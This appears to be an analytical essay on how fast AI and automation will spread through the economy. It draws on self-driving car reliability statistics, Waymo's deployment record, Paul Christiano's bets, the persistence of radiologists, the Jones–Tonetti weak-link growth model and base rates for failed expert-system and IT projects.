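Some physical work needs only equipment that companies can already buy, such as Ford's inspection cameras or a fixed robot arm in a warehouse. New robot bodies matter most where a machine must handle varied objects in places built for people, as in housework, personal care, building repairs and much of final assembly. Many jobs combine tasks that existing hardware can handle with tasks that need a new robot body. For example, AI could write a nurse's notes on the hospital's existing computers years before a robot could safely turn a patient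 in bed.

Delays to Optimus are evidence about when AI will take over manual work, but they provide almost no evidence about AI research or other work done entirely on computers. If a forecast treats the automation of "all jobs" as one event, that event can't happen until capable robots arrive, even if most office work changes long before then.

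## Reliability: from demonstration to unattended service

Unlike developers of humanoid robots, developers of self-driving cars started with working hardware, because carmakers already sold cars that ran for years. They had to add sensors and computers and then make the software reliable enough to drive with nobody watching. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer steered for 98.2 percent of the distance while they worked the pedals. Another 25 years passed before members of the public could hail a car with no one at the wheel.

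### Why a rare mistake needs constant watching

Suppose a driving system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. It will complete 999 out of 1,000 ten-mile demonstrations safely, and a visitor who takes a few rides will probably be convinced that it is safe. But a fleet that drives a million miles a day will make 100 dangerous mistakes a day, so each car needs someone ready to brake. Because nobody knows when a mistake will happen, that person has to watch all 10,000 miles to prevent one crash. A system that completes 99.9 percent of trips safely may save none of the driver's working hours.

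People are also bad at this kind of watching, because they have almost nothing to do when the system works well. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person Uber had hired to supervise the car had been looking at a phone.

The watcher can leave the car once the software reliably detects when it is in difficulty and stops safely. The car then needs help only at those moments, and someone in an office can give it. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, works this way. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses official data for July to September 2026, when Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles. That is about once every 206 miles. If each stop took five minutes of staff time and the cars averaged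 20 miles an hour, staff would spend less than 1 percent as many hours helping as the cars spent driving. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore need very different amounts of labour, depending on whether they detect their own errors in time.

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI team, said in a 2025 interview that each extra nine takes about the same amount of work. If so, a team that reaches 90 percent in two years needs another ten years to reach 99.9999 percent, even though its demonstrations already look impressive at 90 percent. This is an engineer's unproven rule of thumb, but it would explain why people who judge by demonstrations expect a finished product far too soon.

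### The rule of three

It takes a great deal of driving to prove that rare errors are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, since a system any worse would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. For small *p*, this gives:

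*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent, an estimate statisticians get from the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

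Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take even longer than showing that it is below a given limit, because the fleet would have to drive until it had been involved in about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them accumulates much faster. About four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

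Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo did not attempt such a proof and relied instead on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, based on tests and other evidence, that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. It gathered most of its miles by running a service. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that its cars reached one million miles with no human behind the wheel in January 2023. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, according to Waymo.

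That total is close to 275 million, but Waymo has not passed the test of zero deaths, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. The human death rate includes such crashes, so a fair comparison has to count them for Waymo too.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Judging by Waymo's figures, its cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the crash data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver would be. It also leaves out freeways, and the cities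 in the comparison get little snow.

Regulators and the public also have to decide how much reliability is enough. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, which summarises a model comparing 500 scenarios, reports that introducing the cars sooner, so that they could improve sooner, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. A forecast of when driverless cars will arrive therefore depends partly on what risks people will accept from a machine, which forecasters cannot predict from engineering trends.

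### Promises and outcomes

Companies began to announce dates long before anyone had evidence of this kind.

| Date and speaker | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012, Sergey Brin of Google | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Achieved later: Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2013, Nissan | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | Cut back to systems that assist a driver |
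| August 2016, Ford | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 |
| October 2016, Elon Musk of Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| November 2017, General Motors | A large driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | Late, then abandoned: its subsidiary Cruise sold driverless rides from June 2022, and GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
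| April 2019, Elon Musk of Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Late: Tesla opened a small service to invited riders in June 2025 |

These are well-known misses rather than a representative sample, and they vary widely in size. Brin's slip factor is about 1.6, if a service in a few suburbs counts as meeting his forecast. Musk forecast a million robotaxis within about 20 months. After 92 months Tesla is still far short of that number, so his slip factor is already above 4.6.

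Ford's plan depended on Argo AI, a company it owned jointly with Volkswagen. In May 2022 Argo began running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin. That October, *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) described a once fashionable industry that seemed to have lost its way. About a week later, Argo's owners shut the company down. Ford said that profitable driverless cars at a large scale were still a long way off. Argo had reached a technical milestone that many rivals never did, but its owners would not fund the years of work still needed to turn it into a business.

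Cruise got further and failed more suddenly. In October 2023 another driver's car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* attributes the state's later growth in driverless rides entirely to Waymo, because Cruise never resumed its service. GM gave up on the business after spending more than $10 billion.

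Tesla has come closer to its goal, but it still relies heavily on people. Fortune (2025) reported that many of the riders invited to its Austin launch were well-known Tesla fans. In August 2026, its "Robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a human in the driver's seat (Electrek, 2026), so it saved no drivers' labour, however well the software drove.

California's records cover more companies than the famous cases. The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists 11 companies that filed reports in its pilot programme for driverless passenger services between 2018 and early 2024. By August 2026 only Waymo was selling driverless rides in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Not all of the other ten failed. Zoox was giving free rides in San Francisco and selling them in Las Vegas,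 Aurora had turned to trucks, and Pony.ai runs robotaxis in China. Still, a forecaster would have been right to expect at least one of the 11 to succeed, but probably wrong to expect success from one picked at random.

### Paul Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet money at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 percent. He had lowered it to between 50 and 60 percent by mid-2017, and to less than 50 percent by 2018.

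He lost. By July 2023 only the service in Phoenix clearly met the standard, and San Francisco seemed close.

Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from a technology's current limits. Almost everyone he asked in technology and academia thought 50 percent was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. In 2023, he thought he should have said 30 to 40 percent on the same evidence. He had underestimated how much the experts knew about obstacles that are hard to put into words, and how much work serving ten cities would involve. But he thought 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60, because the date depended on chance events such as the pandemic, which set back the whole ride-hailing business.

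He also rejected the common story that everyone had been wildly optimistic about self-driving cars, because most of the technical people he knew had expected to wait well beyond 2023. He attributed the impression of optimism to vague headlines, Musk's statements and high company valuations, though even a modest chance of success could have justified those valuations.

Christiano then considered what the loss implied for transformative AI, which he defined as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He put the probability of such systems by July 2033 at roughly 30 percent. The experience with cars had made him somewhat more cautious, but not enough to go below that figure. He had spent thousands of hours on AI. The AI researchers he most respected thought 30 percent was too low, whereas the engineers he had consulted about cars had thought his estimate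 far too high. He also pointed out that his other predictions about AI had been too cautious about as often as they had been too bold.

A reader in the comments asked Christiano for a new forecast. His median was that it would take another two and a half years, until around the start of 2026, before the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. He added a year for a stricter standard, that the cars could handle more than half of a city's commutes. When another reader asked almost three years later how this had gone, Waymo listed 11 cities, though Christiano thought a few still had waiting lists. He expected the first milestone to come slightly later than he had forecast and the second slightly earlier. He judged that deployment had been faster than most technical people had expected in 2016 but slower than he had, at about the 20th percentile of his own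 expectations.

April 2016 to July 2023 is 87 months. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area after 118 months, on 24 February 2026, when it admitted invited riders in four new cities (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). The slip factor is therefore 118/87, or 1.36. If a city counts only when anyone can use the service, Waymo reached its tenth by 14 October 2026 at the latest, when San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). That is 126 months, so the factor is at most 1.45.

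Both figures treat July 2023 as a deadline, but a forecaster who makes many 60 percent forecasts should expect four in ten to fail. A fairer slip factor would start from the median date Christiano had in mind in 2016. He did not state it, but it must have been earlier than July 2023, so the factor would be somewhat higher. The dozen bets also add little evidence, because they all depended on nearly the same event.

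His loss is also weaker evidence about who was right than it seems. A sceptic who gave ten cities a 10 percent chance had assigned 90 percent to what happened, while Christiano had assigned it 40 percent. The result therefore favours the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. That is a reason to trust the sceptic more next time, but a single toss that lands heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by almost as much, 2 to 1.

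### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's service was in 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company also carries riders in Las Vegas but has not yet opened the service there to everyone (Waymo, 2026). In October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

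Waymo has launched driverless service much faster in later cities than in its first ones. In 2015 Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, on a ride through Austin with nobody else in the car. Waymo took five years from that ride to offer driverless rides to the public anywhere, and more than ten to reach ten metropolitan areas. In Dallas the whole process took about nine months. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced in November 2025 that driving without a human would begin there within weeks. Service opened to invited riders in February and to everyone else on 4 August, according to the August entry in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Most of the delay came before the first reliable service, so its length is a poor guide to how long the next city will take.

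The number of cities Waymo operates in makes its service look more evenly spread than it is. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver. San Francisco and Los Angeles together had over half the fleet. All the miles Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026 equaled about 0.009 percent of what Americans drive in a year.

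California publishes the best data on how much people use the service. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But third-quarter rides were 3 percent below the second quarter's, after Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Waymo's target is a million rides a week nationwide by the end of 2026. If its cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the nationwide figure in September would have been roughly 600,000 a week.

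In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* covers 86 million miles from the service's first thousand days. Streetsblog California (2026) puts the empty share in that study at roughly 45 percent, close to that of ordinary taxis. A driverless car still has to travel to its next customer. According to Hubbard's figures, empty cars also need remote help about as often per mile as occupied ones, so they still require some labour.

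Waymo also needs regulators' permission to expand. Before it could carry passengers in more of California, the Department of Motor Vehicles had to approve the driving and the Public Utilities Commission had to approve a passenger safety plan. The commission dealt with the second request in an August letter (Huneycutt, 2026). Some of the delay since 2015 therefore came from regulation, and some from the pandemic and the cost of cars. Reliability influenced the regulators' decisions, but it doesn't account for the whole delay.

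### How far the lesson applies to other work

One reading of this history is that the need for reliability will delay AI deployment everywhere. Demonstrations impress people years before a system can work unattended, and outsiders underestimate the remaining work. Long tasks make the problem worse. An AI agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 200-step job without an error only 13 percent of the time.

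Christiano thought that people who expected reliability to limit AI in general were reading too much into one example, driving. Even for human drivers, most minutes are easy, and the job is largely to avoid making a mistake in the rare dangerous moment. A driver makes a long series of quick decisions with no chance to check them, whereas a programmer can think for an hour, run tests and correct an error before any customer sees it. If tests catch most of an agent's faulty steps, the agent can redo them, and the 13 percent no longer applies.

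How reliable an AI must be to work unattended depends heavily on the cost of an error. Suppose a person charges $10 to do a task and an AI does it for ten cents. Leaving the AI unattended saves money as long as its error rate multiplied by the cost of an error is below $9.90. If an error costs $100 to fix, the AI can be wrong almost one time in ten. If an error costs $10 million, roughly the value American regulators place on preventing a death, it can be wrong only about once in a million tasks. The second case requires five more nines of reliability than the first and so, by Karpathy's rule of thumb, about six times as much work in total.

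Digital's XCON paid off despite getting a few orders in every hundred wrong, because a wrong order usually meant a missing cable or a part in the wrong place. A car that handled 98 percent of junctions correctly would still need a driver.

Christiano's objection is convincing for work that someone can easily check before it takes effect, such as most programming and many reports. It is weaker for work in which mistakes are serious and take effect at once, such as giving drugs to a patient or controlling a power grid. Some office work, like driving, is also in this second group. A program that drafts payments for a clerk to approve can be wrong fairly often, but one that sends the money itself needs to be far more reliable. Checking also takes time. If a reviewer needs 40 minutes to verify an analysis that would have taken an hour to write, the AI saves at most a third of the time, even if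 it is almost always right.

A forecaster can therefore expect different delays within the same profession, and employers can shorten some of them. A bank can start using a less reliable system if it holds each automated payment for a day so that staff can catch mistakes. Waymo can't add a similar delay, because a driving mistake can cause a collision before anyone has time to review it.

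## Remaining tasks: why partial automation leaves people essential

A system reliable enough to work unattended may still do only part of a job. If the rest needs a person, employers keep hiring, and the amount those people can do limits total output. The best-known example is radiology, in which doctors interpret medical scans, because a leading AI researcher predicted when it would be automated.

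### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage objected.

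AI got much better at reading scans. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reprinted CNN article. Radiologists use such tools to pick out urgent scans, improve images and help summarise reports.

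The United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists than ten years ago, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before. There were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025.

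Some accounts make the boom look bigger than it is. Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't* cites a 55 percent rise in radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, but that is one famous hospital. According to figures Gans quotes, radiologists' pay rose by over 48 percent between 2015 and 2025. Consumer prices rose by more than a third in that time, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

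In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That narrower claim was partly right. A Financial Times article excerpted on Slashdot reports that AI tools now match or outperform experienced radiologists, who use them in their own work. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on hospitals, insurers and patients. Radiologists spend five or six years in residency, so if hospitals had taken the advice, the last trainees would have qualified around 2022 and the present shortage would be much worse.

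### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time, according to an estimate Gans quotes from Mousa. Radiologists spend the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests for imaging. If AI did all the diagnosis at no cost and radiologists spent the time saved on their other duties, each could handle 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, times as many cases. Hospitals could then do the same number of scans with a third fewer radiologists.

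But caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged, more people had health insurance, and AI itself made scans quicker and cheaper. With that increase, the hospitals in this example would need only 17 percent fewer radiologists. Other duties and rising demand can therefore explain why most of the jobs survived, but not why their number grew. The growth suggests that AI has taken over much less than all of the diagnosis.

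One reason is that most of the models answer a single question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows nodules in the lungs. A radiologist would need dozens to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would have to know which one to use. Models also do worse on images from scanners and patients unlike those in their training data. Dark Daily, a trade publication, quotes Mousa as putting the drop in performance at up to 20 percentage points.

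Adding a doctor doesn't necessarily correct an AI tool's errors. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes an experiment by MIT researchers with a tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of radiologists. When radiologists used the tool, their accuracy fell.

Law and money also keep doctors involved even where a model performs well. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Nobody has settled who would be responsible if an AI working alone missed a tumour. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm far more patients than one careless doctor.

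These obstacles could disappear at very different speeds. The government could change the payment rule within a year, and one model that read every kind of scan would replace dozens of narrow ones. Neither change would automate a radiologist's conversation with a surgeon about what to do next.

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their work seemed unusually easy to automate, so their survival should make people more confident about other jobs. But radiology is unusual in having a major customer that refuses to pay unless a licensed person does the work. The survival of radiologists is therefore weaker evidence about the future of translators, whose clients can switch to software whenever they like.

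In his slide talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. Automating three-quarters of a job can raise wages, because the worker gets more done and the remaining tasks become more valuable. If AI can do every task in a job, as it can in taxi driving, wages fall. Waymo still needs remote staff, but far fewer than it has cars.

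### Fifty robots at a General Motors plant

People often confuse automating a task with automating a job. In 2026, union officials blamed 50 new robots for the loss of more than 1,000 jobs at Factory Zero, GM's electric vehicle plant in Detroit. The plant was once GM's troubled showpiece for robots. ITIF's *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers* disputes the union officials' claim. ITIF is a think tank that favours automation, but its main facts are easy to check. The robots reportedly do one task, bolting on body panels. GM had already cut the plant to a single shift in January, when demand for electric vehicles was weak and a federal tax credit had ended. It temporarily laid off 1,300 workers on 16 March.

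The arithmetic also counts against the union's claim. If each robot did the work of one person on each of two shifts, 50 robots would replace about 100 workers. To replace 1,000, each robot would have to do the work of ten people per shift.

ITIF goes too far in the other direction when it argues that automating one task doesn't eliminate the need for workers. That is true of the factory as a whole, but a worker who spends all shift bolting on panels can lose the job to a machine that does only that. The evidence shows that robots can't explain most of the layoffs, but some workers may still have lost their jobs to them.

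### The weak-link model

A whole economy is also a collection of tasks, and some of them may be weak links, tasks that limit total output however cheap the others become. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because a rubber seal failed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use it to estimate how fast AI could make the American economy grow. Their model combines the amounts of all tasks, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ, into total output *Y*:

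*Y* = (α₁*Y*₁^ρ + α₂*Y*₂^ρ + … + αₙ*Y*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Each α is the importance of a task. People or machines can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

The most important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, buyers use more of a task as it gets cheaper, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share of income shrinks. Jones and Tonetti give the example of computers, which are vastly more powerful than they were in 2000, though their share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent.

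When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term for a task shrinks towards zero as the amount of that task grows without limit. The terms for the other tasks remain and keep total output finite.

With σ = 0.5, output follows the same formula as average speed. A driver who covers the first half of a journey instantly still has to drive the second half, so she only doubles her average speed. Likewise, if an economy has two equally important tasks and one becomes free and unlimited, output only doubles.

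The same reasoning works for any group of tasks. Suppose the group earns a share *s* of all income. In this model, that is also the group's share of the sum inside the brackets. If the tasks become free, their terms vanish and the sum falls to 1 − *s* of its old value. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the factor by which output rises:

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The result depends heavily on σ:

| Income share of the tasks that become free | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
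|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 |

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ = 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. That matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2. A 19 percent gain equals about nine years of growth at the usual American rate of 2 percent a year.

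These figures leave out a large gain from moving people and machines to the remaining tasks. The formula assumes that the amount of work on those tasks stays the same. If everyone and everything freed by automation moved to them and was just as productive there as those already doing them, the factor would be (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ)). In their March paper, Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of the economy and σ at 0.3. The first formula then gives a gain of just under a fifth, and the second a gain of 78 percent. The radiology example also assumed this kind of move, since it shifted the time saved on diagnosis to other duties. In practice, people can't change occupations immediately, so the actual gain is somewhere between the two figures. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers move to the remaining tasks.

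Their choice of σ = 0.3 is based on studies of how readily firms replace workers with equipment, which mostly estimate that elasticity at between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those estimates as upper limits on σ, because the studies also capture the automation of new tasks. But the studies measure responses to fairly small price changes, so they are weak evidence about what happens when the price of half the economy's work falls almost to zero.

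### What the model implies for growth

Jones and Tonetti first used the model to ask how much productivity would have grown in American private business if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines doing those tasks kept improving. They found that at least 87 percent of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines would have made the automated tasks so cheap that their share of income fell almost to zero, after which further improvements would hardly have raised productivity. Most of the growth came from extending fast-improving machines to more tasks.

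In the model's simulations of the future, higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Growth therefore speeds up, but how quickly depends on the kind of past automation AI resembles.

- **AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950.** Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration.
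- **The whole economy behaves like the computer industry.** Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

No real economy could reach infinite income, but this mathematical result marks the point at which people no longer hold back growth. The date is also hard to take literally, because the second simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the usual American rate. A safer reading is that the explosion comes some 40 years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, whenever that may be.

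The model implies a delay only in the benefits of AI. Jones warns that weak links may bring some harms sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. Forecasters who count such a disaster as transformative should not choose later dates because of this model.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody kept a record of how many tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it. For each industry, ChatGPT listed tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated the share of each task that machines did in various years. For private business as a whole, these estimates imply a machine share of 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The instructions were still rough, and the printed version for the car industry refers to the "fraction of farms" that had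 automated each task.

In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this method the "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, machines would have improved barely faster than people, and the March version gives no figure for the lost growth. The loss also depends on σ. It is at least 57 percent when σ = 0.1 and 134 percent when σ = 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen.

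The simulations have also changed between versions. The January paper put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in March. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of about 10. Every version still shows slow acceleration, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The model also assumes that once machines take over a task, people never take it back. Cases of overreach contradict this over short periods, as when Tesla put workers back on its assembly line in 2018 and Denver's airport went back to tugs and carts. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption by noting that their data cover periods of a decade or more. That is reasonable for a whole economy, since even GM's Hamtramck plant eventually had far more robots than when it opened. Denver's baggage handlers kept their work permanently, but they were a tiny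 part of the national total.

A related assumption is that firms automate a task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a person. The model therefore leaves out overreach, because no firm buys a robot too early or leaves a good one unused. Failed projects and slow reorganisation still affect the results indirectly, because they lowered the historical rate of automation that the model uses. A forecaster who starts from the slow scenario and adds a further delay for overreach would count some of the same delays twice.

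### Could AI remove the weak links quickly?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the model contains nothing specific to AI. The model treats all ideas as one stock that improves machines on every task, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. It also can't represent AI that improves itself, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. It relies on decades of data from before recent AI, which may have changed how research works. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment instead of population.

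The blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer depend on human labour. Earlier machines could each do one job, so automation moved slowly from task to task. AI with a general ability to learn, combined with general-purpose robots, could take over nearly all the remaining tasks at about the same time. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

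The best reply to Coey's point about bottlenecks is that companies have always had good reasons to automate them. Carmakers, for example, have tried for decades to automate final assembly, with little success. The historical rate of automation already reflects such efforts. But this reply is weaker if AI greatly increases the amount of research, since a million digital engineers might solve a problem that a few hundred human engineers could not. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

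Digital workers would speed up cognitive tasks, but physical tasks would still limit overall progress, so general-purpose robots matter most to the disagreement. The blogger says that robots now need mainly ordinary hardware engineering. That may be right, but Tesla's experience with Optimus suggests that developing durable hands and reaching mass production can each take years. Building robots that do everything people do by 2030 would require solving both problems very quickly.

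Jones accepts part of the criticism. According to Future Economist, he told an audience in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's progress in recent years but might overlook obstacles to using it widely. The two sides also agree more than their forecasts suggest, since growth in the model by Jones and Tonetti explodes once machines can do every task. They mostly disagree about when machines will be able to do the last tasks, which can't be determined from the historical elasticity.

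Small disagreements about the last tasks produce large differences in forecasts. With σ = 0.5 and no movement of workers, making 90 percent of the economy free multiplies output by ten, and making 99 percent free multiplies it by a hundred. Two forecasters could agree on how fast AI will automate the first 90 percent of the economy and still disagree by decades about when AI will become transformative, because only one of them thinks machines will soon be able to rewire a house.

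## How often ambitious automation projects fail

Most of the cases discussed so far are famous because something went wrong, so they help explain how automation fails but not how often. To estimate a base rate, a forecaster needs a list of projects compiled without regard to outcome. Few such lists exist for automation, and the most useful ones cover early expert systems and corporate IT.

### What became of the first expert systems

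Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to gather detailed information on an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. If systems dropped out at a steady rate, companies gave up about 20 percent of the remaining ones each year.

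Gill's analysis suggests that many of these systems failed for managerial reasons rather than technical or economic ones. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed.

*What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes Gill's sample as systems initially reported as successes, so the surviving third is not a success rate for all attempts to build an expert system. A project that never produced a working program had little chance of entering the catalogue. If only half of all projects had produced one, a sixth of all projects would have been thriving in 1992.

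Disuse does not always mean failure, either. Nurminen and colleagues helped develop eight expert systems at Nokia in the late 1980s and later traced what became of them. One, DXCON, worked out which racks, circuit boards and cables a telephone exchange needed. Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries and dropped it around 1997, as fixed-line exchanges became less important to the company. Another, CabCon, designed cables, but its rules could not produce enough of the designs customers needed, and engineers found its output clumsy to correct. It never got beyond limited, mostly experimental use. Both systems were gone by the end of the 1990s, but only CabCon looks like a failure, and its faults were largely technical.

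A system's survival can also be misleading evidence that its automation worked. Nokia's engineers built RFT to help design radio circuits, using rules collected from experienced colleagues. They found the rules extremely difficult to maintain, and the part that survived was the graphical interface. Nokia's project planner could schedule tasks automatically, but most users preferred to move them by hand. Counting both products as surviving expert systems would credit automation for the usefulness of their displays.

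Other evidence on the role of management is mixed. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, in which success depended on the importance of the problem and the developer's characteristics, but not on managerial support. Most of those systems were very small and had a single developer, so they may have needed less managerial support than a large commercial system.

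### Cost overruns in IT projects

Corporate and government IT projects provide a much larger sample. Many automate office work, such as managing staff records or ordering supplies, though few are as ambitious as an attempt to replace a profession. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The researchers obtained about half the data from American government agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest from 29 of the 367 firms they approached. Some of the 29 were consultancies that supplied data on many clients.

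Among the 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost on record, the median project cost what its sponsors had estimated. But projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, because a minority had enormous overruns.

Of the 4,677 projects, 40 percent overran their budgets and 11 percent cost more than twice the estimate. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 26.5 percent originally reported for the second group is a share of only the 1,870 projects that overran, 495 of which more than doubled their budgets.

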